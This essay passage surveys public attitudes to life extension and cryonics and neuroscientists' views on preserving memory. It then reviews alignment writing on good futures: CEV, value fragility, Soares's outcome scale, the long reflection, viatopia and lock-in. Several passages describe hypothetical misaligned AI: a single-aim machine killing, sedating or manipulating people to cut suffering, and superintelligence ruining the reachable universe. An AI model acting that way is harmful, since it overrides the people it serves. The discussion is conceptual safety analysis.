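The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked people more directly about the far future in a survey. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, presents answers from the first 14,866 respondents. The questions included "What should a future civilization strive for?" and "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?" Respondents also chose among 12 scenarios from Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* and said whether they wanted machines far more intelligent than humans.

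The sample is large but a poor guide to public opinion. Anyone could take the survey, which accompanied a book about AI, so it probably attracted people who already found such futures interesting. More volunteers of the same kind would not have corrected this bias. In October 2025 the institute reported that three quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, but this is a view about how to reach the future and does not show what they want it to contain.

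### Living much longer

Survey questions about long life differ in whether they promise youth or health, and in whether the extra life ever ends. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) reports a survey of people recruited in July 2020 through the classified-advertisement site Craigslist in 36 large American cities. Respondents could win a $100 gift card, and 1,478 gave valid answers. They ticked the statements they agreed with on a list that included "if I could remain youthful for another 100 years I would".

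*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) put similar statements to 249 Swiss residents in spring 2025, with the sample matched to the census by age and sex. It added "in good health" to the statement about living indefinitely. The advocacy site Lifespan.io describes another American survey in *Who Wants to Live Forever?*. The researchers asked people whether they would take a pill, developed by doctors, that let them stay at their current age and live forever.

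| Survey | Sample | Offer | Share who would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillett and colleagues | 1,478 US internet users | Another 100 youthful years | 44% |
| Gillett and colleagues | The same people | Living indefinitely, health not mentioned | 26% |
| Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues | 249 Swiss adults | Another 100 youthful years | 24% |
| Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues | The same people | Living indefinitely in good health | 26% |
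| *Who Wants to Live Forever?* | About 900 US adults | A pill to live forever at one's current age | About a third |

The promise of youth may be why one offer in the first two rows was much more popular than the other, but the offers also differed in length, and some people may want another century without wanting to live forever. The Swiss offer of endless good health was no more popular than the American offer that did not mention health. This does not show that health makes no difference, because the countries and recruitment methods also differed. A proper test would randomly assign people to one of two wordings that differ only in the promise of health.

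The Swiss answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. Anyone willing to live indefinitely in good health should also want a hundred youthful years, yet slightly fewer people ticked the second option. Respondents probably ticked the statements that appealed to them without working out what each one implied.

The wording of the pill question may put people off for other reasons. "Forever" could mean being unable to die, which is much less attractive than staying healthy until they choose to die. "At your current age" is a better offer to someone of 25 than to someone of 85. None of the questions asked whether people wanted to be free to decide later, which is all that the aim of ending involuntary death requires.

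### Interest in cryonics

About a fifth of respondents in both cryonics surveys were interested in signing up (the Swiss figure includes those who already had). A 2014 German survey found 22 per cent open to the idea. Similar results from three countries suggest that the interest is real, though it rarely leads to action. In the American survey, 6 per cent said they intended to be preserved, but 81 per cent of those had done nothing to arrange it. Six per cent of all Americans would be about 20 million people. Gillett and colleagues put the number of people who have made arrangements at about 3,100.

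Part of the gap may come from the sample. The Craigslist advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", which could have attracted enthusiasts, and respondents were younger and poorer than Americans in general. Forty-four per cent thought there was a good chance that cryonics would work, compared with 16 per cent of the Swiss. Cost probably also contributes, since 39 per cent of the Americans cited it as a reason for not having signed up. But 49 per cent said they had never thought about it before the survey, and an intention formed while answering a questionnaire may not last.

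The researchers' descriptions may also have influenced the answers. In both surveys, they introduced cryonics as "an experimental practice of emergency medicine" and said that a well-preserved brain might hold enough information to restore consciousness. They did not mention the damage that delays cause. Among the Swiss respondents, 87 per cent said that cryonics should be a matter of personal choice if it met high medical standards, but the only alternative was to call it a violation of common decency. When a question about making it illegal allowed a neutral answer, 39 per cent opposed a ban, 16 per cent supported one and 45 per cent were neutral. Both research teams have ties to cryonics organisations.

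Pearce's proposal to preserve everyone who has not refused would have to make refusing easy, since 29 per cent of the American respondents agreed that death is natural and should not be avoided. Forty-four per cent said they would be significantly more likely to sign up if they could set the conditions for their revival, and 45 per cent worried that their loved ones would not be there.

A survey can record the conditions people set on being revived, but not whether they would still endorse them once awake. A woman who says she would want to come back only with her husband might be glad to be alive without him, or might find the loss worse than she had imagined, and nobody can ask her which until after deciding to revive her.

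### What neuroscientists expect

Expert opinion is more useful on questions of fact, such as whether a preserved brain still holds memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They emailed people who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and offered them $75. They offered $20 to researchers listed in the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. In the first group 33 people replied (12 per cent), and in the second 279 did (7 per cent). Kendziorra works for a cryonics foundation, but the invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that supporters of brain preservation replied at a higher rate than others.

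Most respondents (70.5 per cent) agreed that long-term memory lies primarily in lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". This is encouraging for people who hope that a connectome captures most of a person, although a wiring diagram alone omits the strength of the connections.

Fewer thought that anyone could read the memories out. The researchers asked whether sufficiently advanced science could in principle recover at least one non-trivial memory, such as a password, from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, including its molecules. About 46 per cent agreed and 32 per cent disagreed. Asked what extra information might be needed, with more than one answer allowed, 47 per cent chose recordings of changing brain activity. A majority also thought that reading out a memory would, in at least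 some cases, require knowing the types and locations of individual biomolecules, which electron microscope images cannot show.

The disagreement may be partly about what "storage" means. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, molecular neuroscientists usually think of storage as something concrete, such as a set of strengthened synapses, while systems neuroscientists think of information as being in the computations that circuits perform. Two researchers could therefore agree about what happens in a brain and still give different answers about where it stores a memory.

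In the question closest to cryonics, respondents estimated the probability that a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation would retain enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 75 per cent and 10 per cent. The engram specialists gave a lower median than the conference group (30 per cent against 50), but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance. People who gave high estimates tended to expect high estimates from their colleagues, which suggests that many did not realise how divided the field is.

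For the woman in the cryonics example, the division between optimists and pessimists matters more than the median. Suppose her 3 per cent chance of revival did not allow for the possibility that even a well-preserved brain contains no recoverable memories. If she trusts the optimists, her chance falls to 2.25 per cent, and a $56,000 preservation is worth buying if she values revival at about $2.5 million or more. If she trusts the pessimists, her chance falls to 0.3 per cent, and she would have to value revival at about $19 million or more. Both calculations are generous, because decoding some of her memories is much less than recovering her.

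The researchers also asked for the probability of creating a whole-brain emulation that would reproduce the original brain's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40 per cent with only a preserved brain and general data on how the species' neurons behave, and 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded the activity of that individual's brain cells before preservation. If the respondents are right, recordings made during life could help a person more than some improvements in preservation, although nobody can yet record a whole human brain in such detail.

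The median neuroscientist gave a 50 per cent chance of an emulated nematode worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10 per cent chance of a human by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200. The American internet users were more hopeful about a related question, with a median estimate of 40 years until doctors could, in an ideal case, revive a cryopreserved body. Neither group has a record of successful forecasts on such matters, and some neuroscientists described their own answers as "wild speculation". On the neuroscientists' median estimate, someone preserved today would have to stay in storage for about a century before anyone emulated a human brain.

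## How AI alignment researchers describe a good future

A survey records what people want now, including wishes based on a mistake or a few seconds' thought. Writers on AI alignment often ask what people would want after correcting such mistakes, because a very powerful AI system might act on the answer for a very long time. They therefore write more about who should choose a good future, and how, than about outcomes such as ending involuntary suffering, ending involuntary death or settling space.

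A family planning a holiday can choose a beach in Portugal now, or agree that everyone will read the guidebooks and then vote. Choosing now is quicker. If they wait, they might discover that two of them can't stand the heat, but they might also end up somewhere nobody wanted at the start.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a procedure of this kind for a superintelligent machine in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would follow Fred's instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity as a whole.

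The machine would work out what people would want under four conditions:

- **They knew more.** Fred would then ask for box B.
- **They thought faster.** This includes thinking better, as when another week spent on a problem would lead someone to a simpler solution.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. The machine would leave out the wish to kill.
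- **They had grown up farther together.** The machine would model how people influence one another, and not what each would become alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then look for wishes that these improved people shared. Yudkowsky names three things that make the result less reliable. Spread means a person's wish is hard to predict, perhaps because it depends on a decision she has not made yet. Muddle means she contradicts herself, like someone who would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person she is now.

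Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A mild, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Ruling out a future should also require less agreement than steering towards a particular one. If people's remote descendants would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody can understand today, the machine should stop anyone from destroying all cheesecakes, but it should not fill people's lives with them. Yudkowsky began to doubt these rules before he finished the essay, because it might be too hard for a machine that started with them to replace them with better ones.

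Suffering usually counts as involuntary if the sufferer would not accept it on reflection, so judging it already requires a small extrapolation from what the sufferer thinks now. A woman with a migraine needs very little reflection to reject the pain. The test protects her less well the more the imagined version of her differs from who she is now. If a much wiser version of her would value some misery for reasons she cannot now understand, a machine that followed the wiser version's wishes might let the misery continue.

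Yudkowsky describes ageing, sickness and dying as a background rule of the present world, the opposite of the one he would prefer. But he would not program the AI to abolish it, because he does not think programmers should decide such things for everyone. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes Yudkowsky's proposal as a system for discovering what goals people would want on reflection, in place of any particular moral theory.

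### Whose wishes, and what if they clash

The machine would begin with the wishes of everyone alive, about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote, and give the programmers' wishes no extra weight. He defends this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who want to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt American values would be useless, but they might accept advice to distrust their present selves, extrapolate people's wishes and include the whole world. Yudkowsky thinks he should follow the advice he would give them.

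That rule leaves out animals, the dead and anyone not yet born. The extrapolated majority could decide to give chimpanzees a say later, but chimpanzees would have no part in that decision. Fulfilling Pearce's hopes for wild animals would therefore depend on how much humans turned out to care about those animals.

Digital minds would be in the same position. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80 per cent of people would remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might pass a rule letting anyone with computing power use it however they liked, including to create innocent minds and torture them. The rule would harm none of the voters, so only the other 20 per cent would object. A procedure fair to every living human could therefore permit suffering on an astronomical scale.

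He refuses to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the machine, because he expects that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong and that the mistakes might be impossible to correct. His safeguard is a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the machine off before its final launch, but they could not keep adjusting it until they liked the result.

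The judge would have a very hard job. Yudkowsky expects any good future to shock people today, just as the interracial marriages of 2000 would have shocked even most American abolitionists of 1800. If she felt horror, she would have to decide whether the future was wrong or merely unfamiliar. She could also only answer yes or no to the whole outcome, so she could not accept most of it and reject a part that involved torture.

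Yudkowsky defends making the decision collectively, though a libertarian might prefer a machine that granted each person their own wish. He argues that a collective decision can hand power over to individuals later, but individuals acting separately could not rewrite the rules governing them all. He adds that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so a machine that consulted only the baby might turn it into something no parent would recognise.

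People's wishes may still conflict after all this. Yudkowsky is hopeful because he thinks hatred tends to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Better information would also settle some disputes. If humanity still wanted nothing in common, he thinks the machine should shut down visibly and harmlessly. That is safer than imposing an answer, but it leaves humanity without a plan.

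LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the two main problems with CEV as the difficulty of building it and the possibility that people's extrapolated wishes won't converge. Yudkowsky described the aim without a method for achieving it, and wrote that ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". Different reasonable ways of extrapolating might also lead to different futures, and very detailed models of people might be conscious and suffer. Yudkowsky hopes an approximate model would be enough, because predicting that about 80 per cent of humanity would agree to something requires less detail than predicting one person's answer.

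Eliezer Yudkowsky called his essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV) obsolete two days after writing it, because he had confused CEV as a decision procedure with the kind of world people would live in. He meant the procedure to choose its own successor, which might be a constitution, a legislature or no machine at all.

### Leaving one value out

CEV takes in everything people care about because Yudkowsky thinks a short list of goals would be dangerous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that losing one of several human values could make the future worthless. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted only the feelings people enjoy might give itself the feeling of having helped a friend without helping anyone. A machine that cared about everything except conscious experience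 might make real discoveries across the galaxy with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure that such a machine is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent machine would not find endless repetition pointless, because that judgment depends on a standard the machine would lack. Human boredom is a product of evolution, and he expects most other goal-seeking systems to explore only while exploring is useful, then repeat the best option they have found.

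The argument applies to a machine with only one of the three aims. If told only to minimise suffering, it could kill everyone painlessly, like the ruler in Smart's thought experiment. If its makers forbade killing, it could keep everyone unconscious. If told only to preserve people, it could immediately put them all into cold storage, safe from accidents, and never wake them. In the story *With Folded Hands*, which Yudkowsky mentions in the CEV essay, robots protect human life and prevent pain without regard for liberty.

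The word "involuntary" would rule out permanent sedation, the most obvious of these disasters, because almost nobody would agree to it. But a machine could reduce involuntary suffering by changing what people accept. For example, it might persuade a lonely man that he had always preferred to be alone, which would be easier than finding him friends.

People can still reasonably pursue these aims. A hospice doctor works to reduce pain without thinking of killing her patients to do it, because she has many other values that nobody had to write down for her. The danger comes from giving a powerful machine a short list of aims and no other values.

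*On the fragility of values* replies that human values are fragile only while someone is trying to define them, and fairly robust afterwards. It argues that a machine maximising the sum of fully specified human values and some unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, would still produce a good world. This depends on how the two goals compete. If an extra paperclip always added more to the total than using the same atoms for people, the machine would make only paperclips. If each extra paperclip added less than the last, people could do very well. Another point in the discussion is that things can be plentiful without anyone aiming at them, as carbon dioxide is today. The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because carbon dioxide is a by-product of things people want, and happiness might not be a by-product of what a machine pursues.

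Fragility may also be a problem for CEV. If a very powerful agent can ruin the future by acting on slightly different values, then an agent acting on one person's values might ruin the future for another. CEV can succeed only if people are much more alike on reflection than they seem today, or if they agree to leave one another enough room to live differently.

### How much of the potential counts as success

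In 2022, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares described a scale for judging outcomes, with divisions that came largely from Rob Bensinger. The scale covers all the space that civilisation from Earth could reach before meeting physical limits or the borders of an alien civilisation.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans |
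| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that, but no worse than empty space, with plenty of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

The scale is very demanding if a future's value depends on how many people it contains. On the total view, if the other galaxies within reach stayed empty, a Milky Way without involuntary suffering or death would probably rank as only a "conscious meh", below a universe full of moderately content people. Someone who does not think that more people make a future better could rate it much higher.

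Soares believes that humanity needs superintelligent AI to reach the top of the scale. One reason is defence against aliens. He estimates that if humans somehow never built such AI, there would be a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them, a 30 per cent chance that a misaligned alien-built AI would, and a 20 per cent chance that humans would keep control of their region. He calls such figures rough and unstable. His other reason is that working out what the future should be like is extremely hard, and people could do it far better with the help of greater intelligence.

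He thinks superintelligence is far from sufficient for a good future, because a superintelligence built with methods like today's would by default turn everything within reach into a wasteland. He expects this to be worse, on average, than losing the same space to aliens. But he gives odds of only one to two, or one to three, that many advanced alien species are conscious. If most are not, aliens would be a poor substitute for humanity on the total view, and human extinction would be a greater loss than one would infer from the number of alien civilisations.

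The defensive argument does not require haste. Soares expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away. He wants people to start with an AI aligned well enough for one limited task, preventing others from building dangerous systems, and then take as long as they need to align a machine that could help with everything else. An aligned superintelligence might set up some protections and then return most choices to ordinary people.

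### Time to decide

*What is existential security* quotes Ord's plan for humanity, which has three phases: reaching existential security, a long reflection, and achieving humanity's potential. Existential security means that the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* uses the Global Priorities Institute's description of the second phase as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. It would come before irreversible steps such as spreading to the stars.

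Security has to come first because a small annual risk becomes large over a long period of reflection. If humanity had one chance in 10,000 of destroying itself each year, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection.

Before Hanson (2021) attacked the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, its supporters had suggested lengths ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's perhaps a million years. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* responds that the dispute is about values, claiming that Hanson does not want to steer the future by present human standards at all. That may explain his hostility, but people who do want to steer it still face practical objections.

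Somebody would have to enforce the reflection, because a single determined group could launch probes while it was under way. This would mean watching every group with the means to do so for thousands of years. An authority strong enough to do this might not give up its power when the reflection ended, and it might also decide which conclusions people could reach.

Another objection is that a long reflection could lead to stagnation. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. People often learn what they value by trying it. A society that had only debated life without ageing for 5,000 years might understand it less well than one that had lived it for fifty. The objection is strong against a ban on all new technology but much weaker against a ban only on settling other stars.

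*The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts that people are ready to build powerful AI or similar technologies, even with time to think. It says that people, among other flaws, lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. Repairing these flaws would take a long time and might fail. If that is right, a long reflection by people as they are now could leave them confident in a wrong conclusion.

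### A waystation instead of a destination

MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines viatopia as a stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. Similarly, adventurers lost in the wilderness may not know where to go, but they know that higher ground will give them a better view. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia.

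He contrasts this with designing an ideal society, which people have done badly since Plato, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks the second approach gives too little guidance when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. For example, a government following it would not know whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer.

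MacAskill thinks a viatopia would probably have wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and enough cooperation to avoid war. Its people would reflect on their values and keep many futures possible, and better arguments would tend to win. He calls this list provisional, and it does not include ending suffering or death, though wealth and science could help with both.

The footnotes to the discussion-forum copy of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) define a viatopia more precisely, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of certainly getting a best feasible outcome. A society with a 55 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 45 per cent chance of extinction would meet this definition, because its expected value would be 0.55. The list of desirable features is a better guide than this threshold because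 it would exclude such a society for its high risk.

Readers of that copy raised several objections. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The comparison with high ground partly answers this, because health and peace help with almost any plan. But people can disagree about viatopia's other features as sharply as about utopia. Mathers also noticed that MacAskill had not mentioned concentrated power or wealth, which could let a few people choose the future for everyone.

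Wei Dai, who writes often on these subjects, doubted that better arguments would win. He argued that people disagree about which arguments are better, that most lack the ability or philosophical training to reflect well, and that they often adopt moral views for status without admitting it. He thinks AI may make this worse. His objection is equally serious for the long reflection, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) avoids it only by assuming that a machine could model people reasoning better than they really do.

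A reader called Simon suggested that markets could serve as viatopia if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that an efficient market can leave one person very rich and eight billion in misery, because efficiency means only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Simon agreed that redistribution mattered and that his first comment hadn't explained this. They did not settle who would vote for the redistribution once machines did most of the work and workers had lost the power to strike.

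### Lock-in

All these writers fear lock-in, in which values, rulers or some other feature of society become very hard to change for a very long time. A paper that MacAskill cites, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), claims that if most of the world's economic and military powers deliberately set up an institution and gave it the ability to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. The critic at Crooked Timber observes that the great powers would first have to agree, so the danger would be a possible effect of near world peace.

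That makes this route less likely, but a country that was far enough ahead might not need agreement. The notes for a 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord* suggest that SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The speakers discuss whether the United States could use this lead to keep rivals out of space, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or attacks on launch sites. They also consider whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects the United States to build the capability to do that but choose not to use it.

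Past regimes often ended because a ruler died, his successors changed their minds, or a neighbour invaded. Machines that copied a goal exactly could keep it from changing, and a world government would have no neighbours to invade it. Ending involuntary death would help tyrants too, because a ruler who never aged could stay in power until somebody removed him.

The other two aims could also produce lock-in. Gene editing would shape the judgment of anyone who later reconsidered it, and nobody could call back self-copying probes. A message to a colony a thousand light years away would take a thousand years to arrive, and the colonists could ignore it.

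People could limit some of this damage by making commitments temporary. Governments might agree not to settle other stars for fifty years, with the ban ending unless they renewed it. The expiry date would let later generations correct a mistake, but it would also let them drop a good rule, so a ban on torturing digital minds should probably not expire. Yudkowsky guesses that the successor to CEV would contain a permanent bill of rights, though he would not dare to write one himself.

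Rules for space would have to be in place before settlers left. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* lists deep-space governance among the areas that need work, along with legal rights for AI systems and the danger that people will use AI to seize power. In a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argues that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. Members of a coalition can block one another's attempts to take control, though the coalition can still make a permanent mistake.

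### What the companies have promised

The leaders of AI companies have mostly described particular benefits, such as cures for disease, better mental health, radical abundance and excellent education. According to MacAskill, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has done so at greatest length, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written *Moore's Law for Everything* and *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have commented in interviews.

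These promises are closer to the three aims than CEV or viatopia, because they name outcomes and two of them would relieve much suffering and postpone many deaths. MacAskill considers them far from a complete vision. Superintelligence would transform society, but a list of cures leaves out who would control the machines and whether digital minds would have rights.

The shorter list has some merit because people can check whether a disease still kills anyone, but they could not be sure that a society had reached viatopia. A company that published a complete plan for humanity would also invite criticism for making that choice without being asked.

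Tristan Katz, another reader of MacAskill's essay, thinks positive visions can mislead unless the writer adds that the safest course is to delay superintelligence. He compares such visions to cheerful talk about nuclear power before the bomb existed. Jonas Hallgren replies that delay may not be possible and that people find it easier to work towards something they want than to avoid something they don't.

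### Five points of comparison

| Account | Suffering | People who die beforehand | Use of space | Who decides | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three aims | End it wherever it is involuntary | Preserve those who want it | Settle it | Each person, about her own life | Drug treatments, but not launched probes |
| CEV | Whatever people would want on reflection | No vote for the dead | Whatever people would want on reflection | Everyone alive, as extrapolated | The rules, if extrapolated humanity wants to change them |
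| Soares's scale | Counts against an outcome's value | No separate place on the scale | Nearly all of it, for a strong utopia | People, with help from aligned AI | More while the first AI has only a limited task |
| Long reflection | Decide after reflecting | Lost, unless medicine advances or preservation works | Wait | Humanity, after long debate | Almost everything until the reflection ends |
| Viatopia | Avoid catastrophe and keep a good future likely | No specific provision | Keep options open | Many groups, through reflective decisions | Most choices, but not easily the institutions that protect them |

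The alignment accounts offer least in the column on people who die beforehand. They concentrate on choices that will affect enormous numbers of future people, and someone who dies next week can benefit from those choices only if she has been preserved. CEV would count her wishes while she was alive, including her wish to live, but Yudkowsky does not explain what would happen to those wishes if she died before the machine was ready.

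### Where the accounts conflict

A fair process might decide to keep some suffering, because extrapolated humanity might want to preserve grief, dangerous sports and wild nature with its predators. Grief and dangerous sports would be compatible with ending involuntary suffering as long as people could choose them, but predation would not, because prey animals have not agreed to be hunted. Pearce would have to either accept the decision because the process was fair or reject it because the result was cruel. Only someone who values the process for its own sake has a clear reason to accept it.

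A fixed aim avoids that risk but can preserve a mistake. If people built a machine to end involuntary suffering and defined suffering by facial expressions, it might never help creatures without faces. In Forethought's newsletter, MacAskill describes Cockaigne, a utopia of endless food, sex and youth, and suggests that medieval peasants would probably think today's rich countries resembled it. If those peasants had permanently fixed their ideal, nobody would have added the abolition of slavery later.

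The two approaches can be combined. People could permanently ban the worst things that nearly everyone already rejects, such as the torture of any being that can feel, and leave the rest to a process that later generations could revise. The ban would need very little extrapolation, because a tortured person already wants the torture to stop. People would still have to decide which beings can feel, and they might make a permanent mistake about digital minds.

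During a thousand-year reflection, about 3,000 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach would become unreachable, which hardly matters on the total view. But if medicine stood still and the death rate stayed the same, about 60 billion people would die in that time, roughly half as many as have ever lived. On a person-affecting view, those deaths could be a decisive reason not to wait so long, unless hurrying created a large risk of killing everyone.

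Far fewer people would die during the reflection if it allowed medical research, since people could cure ageing before they had decided what to do with other galaxies. MacAskill also notes that superintelligence could speed up the thinking so much that the reflection might take little calendar time. At 10,000 times human speed, machines could do 10,000 years of philosophy in one year. But ordinary people could not follow the argument at that speed, so they would have to trust the conclusion or take longer to check it. Reliable preservation would also let dying people wait, though they could not take part in the debate.
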